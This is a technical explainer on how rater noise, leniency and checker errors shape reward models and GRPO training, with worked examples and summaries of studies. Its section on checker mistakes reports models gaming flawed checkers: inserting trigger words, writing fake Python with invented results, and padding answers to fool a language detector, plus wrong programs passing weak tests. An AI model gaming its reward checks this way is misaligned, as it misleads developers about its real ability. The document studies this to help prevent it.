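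A pointwise reward model can still recover the right order if the developer assigns raters at random. With many scores and a squared-error fit, the prediction for an output approaches

average a × q + average b

The average leniency is the same for all outputs, so it does no harm. Thumbs-up labels work similarly. If raters give a thumbs-up when the score is above 0, the lenient rater approves a poor summary (q = −1) 84% of the time, while the careful rater approves an average one (q = 0) only 50% of the time, so individual labels mislead. Across both raters, however, the summaries are in the right order, with the poor one getting a thumbs-up 43% of the time and the average one 75%.

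When a developer selects outputs directly by their raw scores, errors do not get this chance to average out. The two-rater examples then apply in full, unless the developer first recalibrates each rater's scores.

Pan and colleagues also used an automatic tool to look for suspect labels in five public datasets. It flagged between 1% and 6% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. These figures are not rater error rates. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two texts people preferred, and a good answer can lose to a better one. Treating the losing answer as bad makes a correct comparison look like a wrong label, which may explain part of the high figures.

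A developer who wants rewards to be comparable across prompts could instead ask one rater to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to limit comparisons to a single prompt. Answers to different prompts also tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify. The rater's leniency cancels only if it is the same for both prompts.

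### What a reward model learns from noisy labels

Suppose one output is truly better than another by 2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. A careful rater whose choices follow the model prefers it 88% of the time, and a rater who picks at random prefers it 50% of the time. If each supplies half of the labels, the better output wins 69% of its comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model has no term for random raters, so the fitted gap is the one that would produce a 69% win rate by itself:

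ln(0.69 / 0.31) ≈ 0.8

The random rater has shrunk the gap from 2 to 0.8. Large gaps shrink the most, because the random labels cap the win rate at 75%.

| True gap | Win rate with the careful rater | Pooled win rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 98% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% | 1.10 |

The outputs are still ranked correctly, because a larger true gap always gives a larger pooled win rate if the random rater supplies the same share of labels everywhere. With enough labels, random raters make the reward model less decisive without making any output look better than it is. In raw scores, by contrast, noise produces extreme values. A Bradley-Terry model with a reliability term for each rater can keep the reward gaps from shrinking.

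Smaller gaps between outputs' rewards make the subsequent training change the model less. In Liu and colleagues' formula for the optimal model, the odds between two outputs change by a factor of e^(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With τ = 1, two initially equally likely outputs end up at odds of 7.4 to 1 if the gap is 2, but 2.2 to 1 if it is 0.8. If all gaps shrink by the same proportion, a weaker penalty could make up for it.

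Uneven noise is harder to repair because it can change the order in which the reward model ranks answers. Suppose accuracy is truly worth 2 points and good formatting 1. All raters can judge formatting, but half can't check facts and choose at random between an accurate and an inaccurate answer. The reward model then gives accuracy 0.8 points and formatting still 1, so it ranks a well-formatted wrong answer above a plain correct one.

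*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) makes the same distinction for a reward that is a weighted sum of an output's features. If labels flip independently of those features, and the features are symmetrically distributed, the fitted weights all shrink by the same factor. If the flips depend on the features, the relative weights change, even when only a minority of labels flip. In simulations, the angle between the fitted and true weights averaged about 9° with correct labels. With 10 to 40% of labels flipped, it averaged about 22° when the flips were random and 34° when they depended on an irrelevant feature. Correcting for the overall flip rate restored some of the weights' lost scale but left both angles unchanged.

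The 22° angle shows that random errors also do damage when data are limited. Luo and colleagues saw this in a small language model too. They trained it on 19,852 comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the language model to preferences without a separate reward model. With 10% of the labels flipped at random, its win rate against a model trained on the original labels was 46%. With 30% flipped, the win rate was 34.5%, and correcting for the known flip rate raised it to only 40%, so shrinkage explains just part of the loss.

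More data should help against random errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. The relationship the theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The proposed explanation is that averaging out noise takes more samples.

### How inflated rewards return

A large preference dataset can still contain few examples of some kinds of output. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first option with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third option has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, the fit has no finite solution, because raising the third option's estimated reward always makes the observed win more probable. Choosing the option with the highest estimated reward then selects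 the third, whose true reward is 0.

In the example, the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If half of the labels were random, the chance of this mistake would rise to 38%. The chance also grows with the number of rarely compared options. Without random labels, if ten such options are each compared once with the best option, the chance that at least one wins is 96%.

Finite estimates can also mislead. Suppose raters compare each of twenty unusual styles of answer with the usual style 25 times, and all the styles are equally good. The estimated gap for each has a standard error of about 0.4, and the highest of the twenty will be about 0.75 on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the fitted reward in place of the raw score. Pooled noise shrinks real differences without shrinking these accidental ones. If half of the labels were random, a style that was better by 2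 points would have an expected gap of about 0.8, barely more than the average highest gap among the twenty equal styles.

Reinforcement learning makes such accidents more likely to matter. Liu and colleagues point out that training changes the distribution of outputs, so the model may start to produce outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. Training also pushes the model towards outputs with high predicted rewards, including those whose rewards are most overestimated.

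Unlimited data would remove sampling error but not every overestimate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the fitted model is too simple to match reality. The model's errors can be small or even zero on average, but an optimizer that chooses the option with the highest prediction still chooses one that the model greatly overestimates.

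### Raters tied to one kind of prompt or output

More labels don't help if the errors follow a pattern, such as the shared shift that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect among strained raters. The errors in the reward then depend on which raters scored which outputs.

Suppose the lenient rater gives absolute scores to all the coding outputs and careful raters score everything else. A pointwise reward model learns to give coding outputs an extra 1.5 points. This does no harm when outputs to the same coding prompt are compared with each other, but coding outputs will dominate any selection across prompts. If the lenient rater instead scores all the outputs from a newer model, the error distorts comparisons between outputs to the same prompt, and the reward model can learn to give extra points to anything written in the newer model's style.

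Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the effect of rater leniency but not differences in what raters prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask specialised questions and like detailed answers full of jargon, and other users who ask simpler questions and like simpler answers. When people rate the answers to their own prompts, the data don't show whether jargon suits the question or the person who asked it. A reward model might learn either explanation, and the two lead to different rewards when a layperson asks a specialised question.

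The researchers tested a similar case with HH-RLHF, in which people judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. An expanded version adds artificial labels for the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of answers to prompts from the harmlessness set. They told the reward model which objective applied and varied how often that objective matched the prompt type. When the two always matched in training, the model did well on new examples of the same combinations, but its accuracy on the missing combinations was just below 55%. Accuracy improved as training included more of those combinations.

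An ordinary held-out test can miss this failure because it pairs raters with prompts the same way the training data does. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples where the two qualities conflicted, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

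Assigning raters to prompts at random breaks the link between rater and prompt. Neither this nor any of the designs below removes a bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for longer outputs.

| Design | Leniency | Scale use | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater compares two outputs | Cancels | Cancels | Shrinks the learned gaps |
| One rater ranks all candidates for a prompt | Cancels | Cancels, except for ties | Shrinks the learned gaps; one error can affect several pairs |
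| One rater scores all candidates, and the developer uses score differences | Cancels | Gives some raters more weight | Remains in every difference |
| Different raters score different candidates, assigned at random | Adds errors | Adds errors | Favours erratic raters among three or more candidates |
| Different raters score different kinds of output | Becomes part of the reward | Becomes part of the reward | Affects some kinds of output more than others |
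| Pooled absolute scores train a reward model, with raters assigned at random | Averages out | Averages out | Averages out where scores are plentiful |
| Pooled absolute scores train a reward model, with raters tied to prompt types | Shifts the rewards of whole prompt types | Stretches or shrinks gaps by prompt type | Makes some prompt types less certain |
| Pooled absolute scores select outputs directly | Favours lenient raters | Favours raters with widely spread scores | Favours erratic raters |

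## Reinforcement learning against several graders at once

During reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new outputs, and the training code needs to score each one straight away. Developers often have several raters, such as a judge model for accuracy, another for style and a program that checks the format, score every output and then add up the scores. GRPO then subtracts the mean total for a group of outputs to the same prompt from each output's total, which cancels the raters' leniency but not their noise. How much noise reaches the model depends on how widely each rater's scores vary and how the code rescales them. The effect on training also depends on whether the model can learn to produce the outputs that a rater wrongly rewards.

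### Two judges with different amounts of noise

Suppose two judges score the same quality, which has variance 1. Both have a = 1 and their errors are independent. The noisy judge has σ = 2, like the erratic rater in the earlier examples, and therefore a reliability of 0.20. The precise judge has σ = 0.3, which gives

precise judge: 1 / (1 + 0.3²) = 1 / 1.09 = 0.92

The plain average of the two scores equals the quality plus half the sum of the errors. The variance of that error is (0.09 + 4) / 4 = 1.0225, which gives

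plain average: 1 / (1 + 1.0225) = 0.49

Adding the noisy judge's scores to the precise judge's nearly halves the reliability. The noisy judge's scores have a variance of 5, compared with 1.09 for the precise judge's, so they largely determine the total.

An obvious remedy is to scale each judge to unit variance before averaging. The code divides the precise judge's scores by √1.09 = 1.044 and the noisy judge's by √5 = 2.236. In the sum of the rescaled scores, quality has the coefficient

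1/1.044 + 1/2.236 = 0.958 + 0.447 = 1.405

and the noise has the variance

0.09/1.09 + 4/5 = 0.083 + 0.8 = 0.883

The reliability is therefore

rescaled average: 1.405² / (1.405² + 0.883) = 0.69

That is better than 0.49 but well below the precise judge's 0.92. The highest-scoring output in a group of four would have an average quality of 0.99 with the precise judge alone, 0.72 with the plain average and 0.86 with the rescaled average.

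Equalising the variances doesn't equalise the reliabilities, because dividing a judge's scores by a constant scales the signal and the noise by the same factor. After rescaling, quality still accounts for 92% of the variance in the precise judge's scores and only 20% in the noisy judge's, but both judges now have equal weight. The second judge would need a reliability above about 0.78 for this equally weighted pair to do better than the precise judge alone. Weighting each judge in inverse proportion to its noise variance avoids the loss of reliability, but adding a second judge this noisy only raises the reliability from 0.917 to 0.919.

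Rescaling helped in this example because the unreliable judge's scores were the more widely spread. If the second judge is instead the barely discriminating rater from the first section (a = 0.2, σ = 0.5), the plain average has a reliability of 0.81 and the rescaled one only 0.65. That rater's scores hardly vary, so they do little harm to the plain average, but rescaling increases their spread and gives their noise more weight.

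### Normalising several rewards: GDPO and CorrGRPO

GRPO adds the rewards together before normalising them, which can hide real differences between outputs. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) gives an example with two outputs and two pass/fail rewards. If one output fails both checks and the other passes one, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71, using the sample standard deviation. If the other output passes both, the advantages are the same, although the gap in total reward is twice as large.

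Their method, GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), normalises each reward within the group before adding them together. The advantages are then ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. GDPO also normalises across the whole batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. On AIME, a mathematics competition, two models were up to 6.3% and up to 2.3% more accurate when trained with GDPO than with GRPO. GDPO also did better on a tool-calling task where one reward measured correctness on a scale from −3 to 3 and the other was 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise.

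Equal weighting is a sensible starting point for rewards like these, which measure different things on scales chosen for convenience. It is a worse starting point when judges measure the same thing with different amounts of noise. In a large group, GDPO combines the scores of the precise and the noisy judge into the rescaled average, which has a reliability of 0.69.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines the denominator. The variance of a sum of rewards is the sum of all their variances and covariances, so a reward with a wide spread can dominate it. In the paper's example, four outputs each receive three rewards. The first two rewards are almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and the third is only weakly correlated with either (0.11). The third reward's variance is 14.17, which is 91% of the total of 15.55.

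CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which has no scale. In the example, the denominator falls from √15.55 = 3.94 to √5.39 = 2.32. This makes every advantage in the group 70% larger but does not change the order of the outputs, because the numerator is still the total reward minus the group's mean. That order still depends mostly on the reward with the wide spread. For the precise and the noisy judge, CorrGRPO would enlarge all advantages by 68%, and the reliability of the total would stay at 0.49.

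CorrGRPO nevertheless did well in coding experiments with seven rewards, including whether the program compiled, whether it passed the tests and how fast it ran. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its average pass rate over four benchmarks was 51.5%, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. Because programs rather than judge models computed the rewards, these gains are weak evidence of how CorrGRPO would perform with a panel that includes an erratic judge.

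### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

A single precise judge can also harm training if a prompt's outputs are all about equally good. Suppose a judge scores four nearly identical summaries 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1. The standard deviation is 0.07, so GRPO's advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 4, 6, 6 and 8 give the same advantages. GRPO therefore reinforces a difference of a tenth of a point, which may be pure noise, as strongly as a difference of two points.

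Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give the general argument. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group's advantages a variance of 1, of which noise makes up

σ² / (Var(q) + σ²) = 1 − reliability

where the reliability is the one within that group. The table shows this share for the two judges.

| Standard deviation of quality within the group | Noise share, precise judge (σ = 0.3) | Noise share, noisy judge (σ = 2) |
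|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

If the code only subtracts the mean, the precise judge's noise keeps its standard deviation of 0.3 in every group. If the code also divides by the group's standard deviation, the noise in the last row grows to a standard deviation of 1, and a group with real differences in quality gets no larger an update than the group in that row.

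Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight outputs per prompt and scores from a reward model. Leaving out the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On a set of creative writing prompts, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, with error margins of around 3 to 4 points either way. They repeated the comparison with two rewards that also encouraged diverse answers. Leaving out the division improved the AlpacaEval result with both rewards, but lowered the creative writing result by 0.9 points with one of them. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass/fail checks.

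These results fit the explanation, but the experiment didn't vary or measure the reward model's noise. Leaving out the division also changes how much each prompt counts, which could have helped for reasons unrelated to noise. In the GDPO study, the rewards were much less noisy, and leaving out the division brought no overall benefit. On the tool-calling task, the model trained without the division matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to learn the output format.

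Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derive a lower bound on the error in the update. GRPO estimates the update for a prompt by averaging over K outputs. Each output contributes its advantage times a vector, s, that points in the direction that makes the output more probable. The expected squared error of this average is at least

(1/K) × (σ² / RV) × E‖s‖²

where RV is the variance of the rewards for that prompt. The bound grows as RV shrinks. It can't grow without limit, however, because RV includes the noise, which makes σ²/RV the same noise share as in the table. For the precise judge, reducing the standard deviation of quality from 1 to 0.1 raises this factor from 0.08 to 0.90, about elevenfold. A larger group lowers the bound but doesn't change the noise share.

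The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, using only a quarter of the prompts at each step. The model solved 21.1% of the puzzles when trained on the quarter with the highest reward variance, and 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% with the next three quarters in descending order. The results drop sharply between the second and third quarters but rise slightly in the fourth, although the study's text suggests a drop at every step. Sokoban's rewards are exact, so the experiment shows that the model learns less from prompts with little reward variance, but it doesn't show that a rater's noise is the cause.

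Wang and colleagues therefore propose a filter that ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps enough of the top ones to account for, say, 90% of the total variance. With GRPO, this raised the success rate on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1%, but lowered it on FrozenLake, a navigation game, from 70.9% to 67.9%. In a separate test on FrozenLake, they made the character's moves increasingly random. The filter's benefit disappeared once 80% or more of the moves were random, because the variance then came mostly from luck.

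Noisy judges would cause the same problem. The noisy judge's scores for four equally good outputs have an expected variance of 4, while the precise judge's scores for outputs that differ in quality have a variance of 1.09. If different prompts go to different judges, a filter on raw variance will favor the prompts that went to the noisy judge.

Normalising each reward separately can amplify noise even when every judge is precise. Suppose one judge scores accuracy and another scores tone, each with noise of σ = 0.3, and a prompt's outputs differ in accuracy (with variance 1) but not in tone. If the code adds the scores before normalising, accuracy accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 85% of the variance in the total. If it normalises each judge's scores first, as GDPO does, the tone scores, which are pure noise, are scaled up to variance 1, and accuracy's share falls to 46%. CorrGRPO avoids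 this effect because its denominator doesn't shrink when the scores move closer together.

### Checkers that make random mistakes

An automatic checker that only passes or fails an output can make two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate, ρ+, is the chance that it passes a wrong output, and the false-negative rate, ρ−, is the chance that it fails a right one. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average rewards are

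right output: 1 − ρ−

wrong output: ρ+

difference: 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

With a perfect checker, the difference in expected reward between right and wrong outputs would be 1. If a share p of the group is right, the group's average reward is ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) × p. Subtracting this average from each output's expected reward gives a right output an expected advantage of (1 − ρ+ − ρ−) × (1 − p) and a wrong one −(1 − ρ+ − ρ−) × p. Both are what a perfect checker would give, multiplied by 1 − ρ+ − ρ−. For example, a checker with ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2 gives expected advantages 70% as large as a perfect checker's.

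Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't make up for the loss. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues show in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) that the update is then multiplied by the signal factor and by the ratio of the true to the observed standard deviation. With the same checker, the update keeps 70% of its size when half the outputs are right, 45% when one in twenty is right, and 36% when nineteen in twenty are. When nearly all the outputs are right, or nearly all are wrong, the checker's mistakes cause most of the variation in the rewards.

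The sign of the signal factor also determines whether training makes the model better or worse. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled how the share of wrong outputs changes during GRPO. They found that it falls when the factor is positive, stays constant at zero and grows when the factor is negative. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, adding artificial errors to the checker. As they had predicted, accuracy on new problems rose with a positive factor and fell with a negative one. In their theory, random mistakes only slow learning down when the factor is positive, and accuracy eventually reaches the same level as with a perfect checker.

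El Mansouri and colleagues reach a less optimistic result, proving that training with random mistakes settles at a strictly lower accuracy. The two results are compatible because El Mansouri and colleagues include a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model, while the basic version of the first result does not. The penalty outweighs a smaller reward gap sooner.

The previous section's formula for the optimal model gives the size of the effect. Suppose the model starts with 20% of its outputs right, GRPO only subtracts the mean, and the penalty has strength τ = 0.25. With a perfect checker, the odds of a right output rise by a factor of e^(1/0.25) = 55, which raises accuracy to 93%. With a signal factor of 0.7, the odds rise by a factor of e^(0.7/0.25) = 16, and accuracy reaches only 80%. Lowering τ to 0.175 would bring accuracy back to 93%.

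### Mistakes the model can learn to trigger

These results assume that the checker makes random mistakes at constant rates throughout training. A real checker may wrongly accept one kind of output more often than others, and the model can learn to produce more of it. The false-positive rate measured before training is then a poor predictor of the later rate.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of random and systematic checker mistakes on training models to add decimal numbers, a task where a program can compute the exact answer. Two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect checker. Moderate rates of random mistakes slowed training but had little effect on the final accuracy, which agrees with the theory.

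Systematic false negatives also mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common way of formatting formulas, the models stopped using that format and then learned normally. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English, so almost every answer failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

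Systematic false positives did more lasting damage. One checker accepted any answer within a set relative error of the right one. By about step 50, its false-positive rate was close to 1, so the signal factor was close to 0 and accuracy stopped improving. Another checker passed any output that contained a specific word. Accuracy levelled off below its normal maximum when the word was "Certainly" and fell almost to zero when it was "python".

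The models learned to write the kind of answer that tends to contain the trigger word, rather than just adding the word to their usual answers. When the trigger was "Certainly", they wrote an ordinary worked solution with a polite opening, and when it was "python", they wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented result. At the start, an ordinary answer had about a one in five chance of being right, while an answer with the trigger always passed, so training favoured the trigger over correct arithmetic.

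To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to outputs containing each trigger. They repeated the experiment on OLMo with many three-token phrases. Common phrases tended to cause a collapse if their average was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative average usually disappeared before they could do harm, but those with a positive average could spread along with the correct answers.

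The overall error rate predicted the damage poorly. When the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing only those above the right answer or only those below it, the initial false-positive rate fell but the outcome was worse. The one-sided range may have taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

When a perfect checker was used at one step in ten, most of the cases that had plateaued still improved, but later. In the case that collapsed, using it this often only slowed the decline, and preventing the decline required a perfect checker at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct answers.

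If several raters' scores are added up, the model can easily raise the total by exploiting any rater that has a weakness. In the GDPO study, Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often maximises the easy one, however the two are weighted. They got better results by counting the easier reward only when the harder one reached a set threshold. If the harder reward comes from a reliable checker and the easier one from a weaker judge, this rule should also limit what the model can gain by exploiting the judge, though the study didn't test that.

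### Wrong programs that pass real tests

The errors in the arithmetic experiments were artificial. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises that people use for training. Some wrong programs pass because each exercise has only about three tests. Such a program passes every time the model writes it, so the error doesn't average out.

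Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. There were two groups of five training runs, each lasting 400 GRPO steps, and all used the same 250 exercises, 1.5-billion-parameter model and settings. Models in one group were rewarded for passing the original tests, while those in the other had to pass a much larger suite of about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang then used the larger suites to evaluate all the models on exercises they hadn't trained on.

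The weak tests did little harm. Models trained on them earned 8.4 points more reward during training but scored 0.20 points lower on the new exercises, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. That difference was clearly below the 1.5 points Zhang had set as the limit for a negligible effect, as it was for two other small models. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger tests didn't grow during training.

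Zhang examined all 2,821 outputs that the weak tests had rewarded but that failed the larger tests, and found that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others had failed for different reasons, such as faults in the larger tests. In 12% of the groups where at least one output passed the weak tests, every output that passed them failed the larger tests, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to outputs that failed the larger tests.

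The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seems to have selected existing mistakes without teaching the models to look for gaps in the tests. In the arithmetic experiments, one trick worked on every problem, and each success reinforced it. The gaps in a test suite differ from one exercise to the next, so exploiting one doesn't help with the others, which may explain why the results differed. The result may not hold for larger models or longer training, where a model could discover a more general trick.

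Training on the weak tests may also have done local damage. On the 47 new exercises whose original tests were weak, the models trained on the weak tests ended 1.6 points behind. But Zhang ran this analysis after seeing the data, five exercises accounted for 60% of the gap, and the other two models didn't clearly show the same thing.

A developer can find the weak tests before training with little computation. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the larger ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded outputs during training. For the other two models, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70. The check predicts which exercises will reward wrong programs, but not how much those programs will harm the model.

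### Correcting for a checker's error rates

If a checker's mistakes are random and the developer knows how often it makes them, a simple formula removes their average effect. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward r with

corrected reward = (r − ρ+) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

The corrected reward averages 1 for right outputs, where r averages 1 − ρ−, and 0 for wrong outputs, where r averages ρ+. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, a pass becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Individual rewards are still wrong as often as before.

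To estimate the error rates, the researchers set aside a fifth of the training problems, altered half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted each checker's mistakes. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this gave about 750 right and 750 wrong answers. The checkers were reward models that passed an answer if its score was high enough. AceMath-7B-RM rarely passed a wrong answer (ρ+ = 0.02) but failed many right ones (ρ− = 0.39). An altered number may be easier or harder to detect than a mistake made by the model being trained, so the error rates during training may not be exactly the same.

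With this checker and a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. This 6.7-point gain was the largest with real reward models. The other three combinations of model and checker gained between 2.3 and 4.5 points. On programming problems, where the checker passed 53% of the wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

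In these experiments, the correction only scales the advantages, because one pair of error rates was used for all problems. Every reward changes by the same formula, and subtracting the group's mean removes the ρ+ in the numerator, leaving a constant multiplier. For AceMath-7B-RM, that multiplier is 1 / (1 − 0.020 − 0.392) = 1.70. The correction therefore enlarges every advantage by 70% without changing which outputs the model learns from, much like a higher learning rate or a weaker penalty. In a test with artificial errors, the corrected model scored 71.0%, compared with 65.7% for one trained with a perfect checker. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as regularisation. Larger updates may instead have suited the model, which a developer could test by adjusting the learning rate with uncorrected rewards.

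In standard GRPO, multiplying the rewards by a constant has no effect, because dividing by their standard deviation cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect checker would have produced. With one of the reward models, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 76.5% to 79.1%. They also tried the corrected rewards with the ordinary division, which by their own argument gives the same advantages as uncorrected GRPO. Accuracy fell to 72.8%. The 3.7-point drop from 76.5% therefore probably reflects chance differences between runs, and several of the reported gains are smaller than that drop.

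The correction can also make the combined reward less reliable when several checkers score the same output. Suppose a good checker makes each kind of mistake 5% of the time and a poor one 35% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and half of the outputs are right. Their signal factors are 0.9 and 0.3, so the correction multiplies the good checker's verdicts by 1.1 and the poor checker's by 3.3. Each checker's corrected reward is right on average, but the poor checker has three times the weight of the good one. The sum of the corrected rewards has a reliability of 0.28, compared with 0.57 for the uncorrected sum and 0.81 for the good checker alone.

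## Auditing raters before their scores are used

To correct a checker's mistakes, a developer needs to know its error rates, and correcting any other rater requires similar figures. The developer can measure most of these before training starts, which takes little work if planned for when collecting the scores.

### What to collect

| What to collect | What a developer can then estimate | What is lost without it |
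|---|---|---|
| Stable rater identifiers | Anything about an individual rater | Differences between raters look like differences between outputs |
| Random assignment of outputs to raters | Differences in leniency from average scores | A high average may mean a lenient rater or better outputs |
| Overlapping outputs that link all raters | Differences in leniency on the same outputs, and agreement | Unlinked groups of raters are hard to compare |
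| Anchor items (outputs of agreed quality) | Leniency, discrimination and total noise, measured against the agreed quality | Errors that all raters share stay invisible |
| Hidden repeats | The part of the noise that changes from one scoring to the next | Passing lapses look the same as lasting quirks |

A human rater's identifier can be an anonymous code that stays the same across sessions. A judge model's identifier should include the exact model version, the prompt and the sampling temperature, because changing any of these can change the scores. Recording the time of each score and its position in the session also helps.

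The overlap in what raters score has to connect all of them, directly or through other raters. Suppose raters A and B score one batch of outputs, and raters C and D score another. If C and D give higher scores, they may be more lenient or their batch may be better, and the scores fit both explanations equally well. A single rater who scores outputs from both batches links the two groups.

Randomly assigning outputs makes it possible to compare raters' leniency, but less precisely than having them score the same outputs. If two careful raters (σ = 0.5) each score a separate random set of 100 outputs, the estimated difference in their leniency has a standard error of 0.16. If both score the same 100 outputs, the standard error is 0.07, because differences in output quality cancel.

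Anchors and repeats need only be a small share of a rater's work, such as 25 anchors and 25 repeats in 500 scores, or 10%. With 25 anchors, the standard error of the rater's leniency is σ/√25, which is 0.1 for the careful rater and 0.4 for the erratic one. The 25 repeats give σ to within about 14%, easily enough to tell these two raters apart.

The set of anchors should resemble the outputs that will be compared in training and include several good anchors, because raters are less reliable when outputs are close in quality.

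### Leniency

A rater's leniency is the average difference between their scores and the agreed scores on the anchors. Their discrimination is the slope of the line fitted to a plot of their scores against the agreed scores.

In Sunkavalli's audit of essay judges, a few anchors (essays with human scores) were enough to estimate each judge's leniency fairly well. Sunkavalli calculated how far each judge's scores differed from the human scores on average, subtracted that difference from the judge's scores on other essays, and measured the remaining error. The typical error was 191 points out of 1000 with no correction, 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the error remained because it came from disagreements about particular essays rather than from leniency.

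When raters score different outputs on an ordered scale, the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, can estimate quality and leniency together:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the rater chooses category k, θ is the quality of the output, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, λ is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of getting from category k − 1 to category k. A rater who happened to receive weak outputs doesn't get a high severity estimate for that reason, because other raters also gave those outputs low scores.

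Sunkavalli's fit sets the severity of the human scores at 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a severity of 2.34, so its odds of choosing a category over the one below are e^−2.34 times the human odds, or about a tenth. Where the human score is equally likely to fall in either of two adjacent categories, Sonnet 4.6 chooses the higher one only 9% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, with a severity of −0.38, chooses it 59% of the time. Sonnet 4.6's 189-point gap from the human marks equals almost one 40-point step on each of the five criteria.

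Every judge in that audit scored every essay, and the raw averages put the judges in the same order as the model did. The model is more useful when raters score different outputs. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI companionship, used three judge models, which differed in leniency by up to 0.95 points on the English conversations. One system ranked first on a plain average of scores from judges in other model families, third after the researchers subtracted each judge's leniency, and second in the final ranking from their item response model. On the Chinese conversations, where the judges differed by 0.61 points, leniency did not change which system came first.

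Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend the same family of models for correcting human labels. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives another reason to use them: the steps on a rating scale may not be equally far apart. Averaging the scores as if the steps were equal can reverse comparisons, and more data won't fix this.

Sachdeva and Boudol used human ratings as anchors in their study of hate speech. They fixed the scores of 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people, at the values estimated from those ratings. They then estimated the severity of nine language models. All nine were less severe than the median person, which in this study means they were quicker to see signs of hatefulness. Llama 3.3 70B was the least severe, at −1.27. Its odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were 3.6 times those of a rater with a severity of 0.

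Language models and human raters do not always differ in severity. *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper from April 2026, applied the Rasch model to scores for school English work and found that a language model was about as severe overall as a human expert.

A judge's severity also depends on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by almost half. Of the nine models, the four that scored lowest on a general capability index changed significantly. In Sunkavalli's audit, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some judges' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. A developer should therefore score the anchors with the same prompt and rubric used in training.

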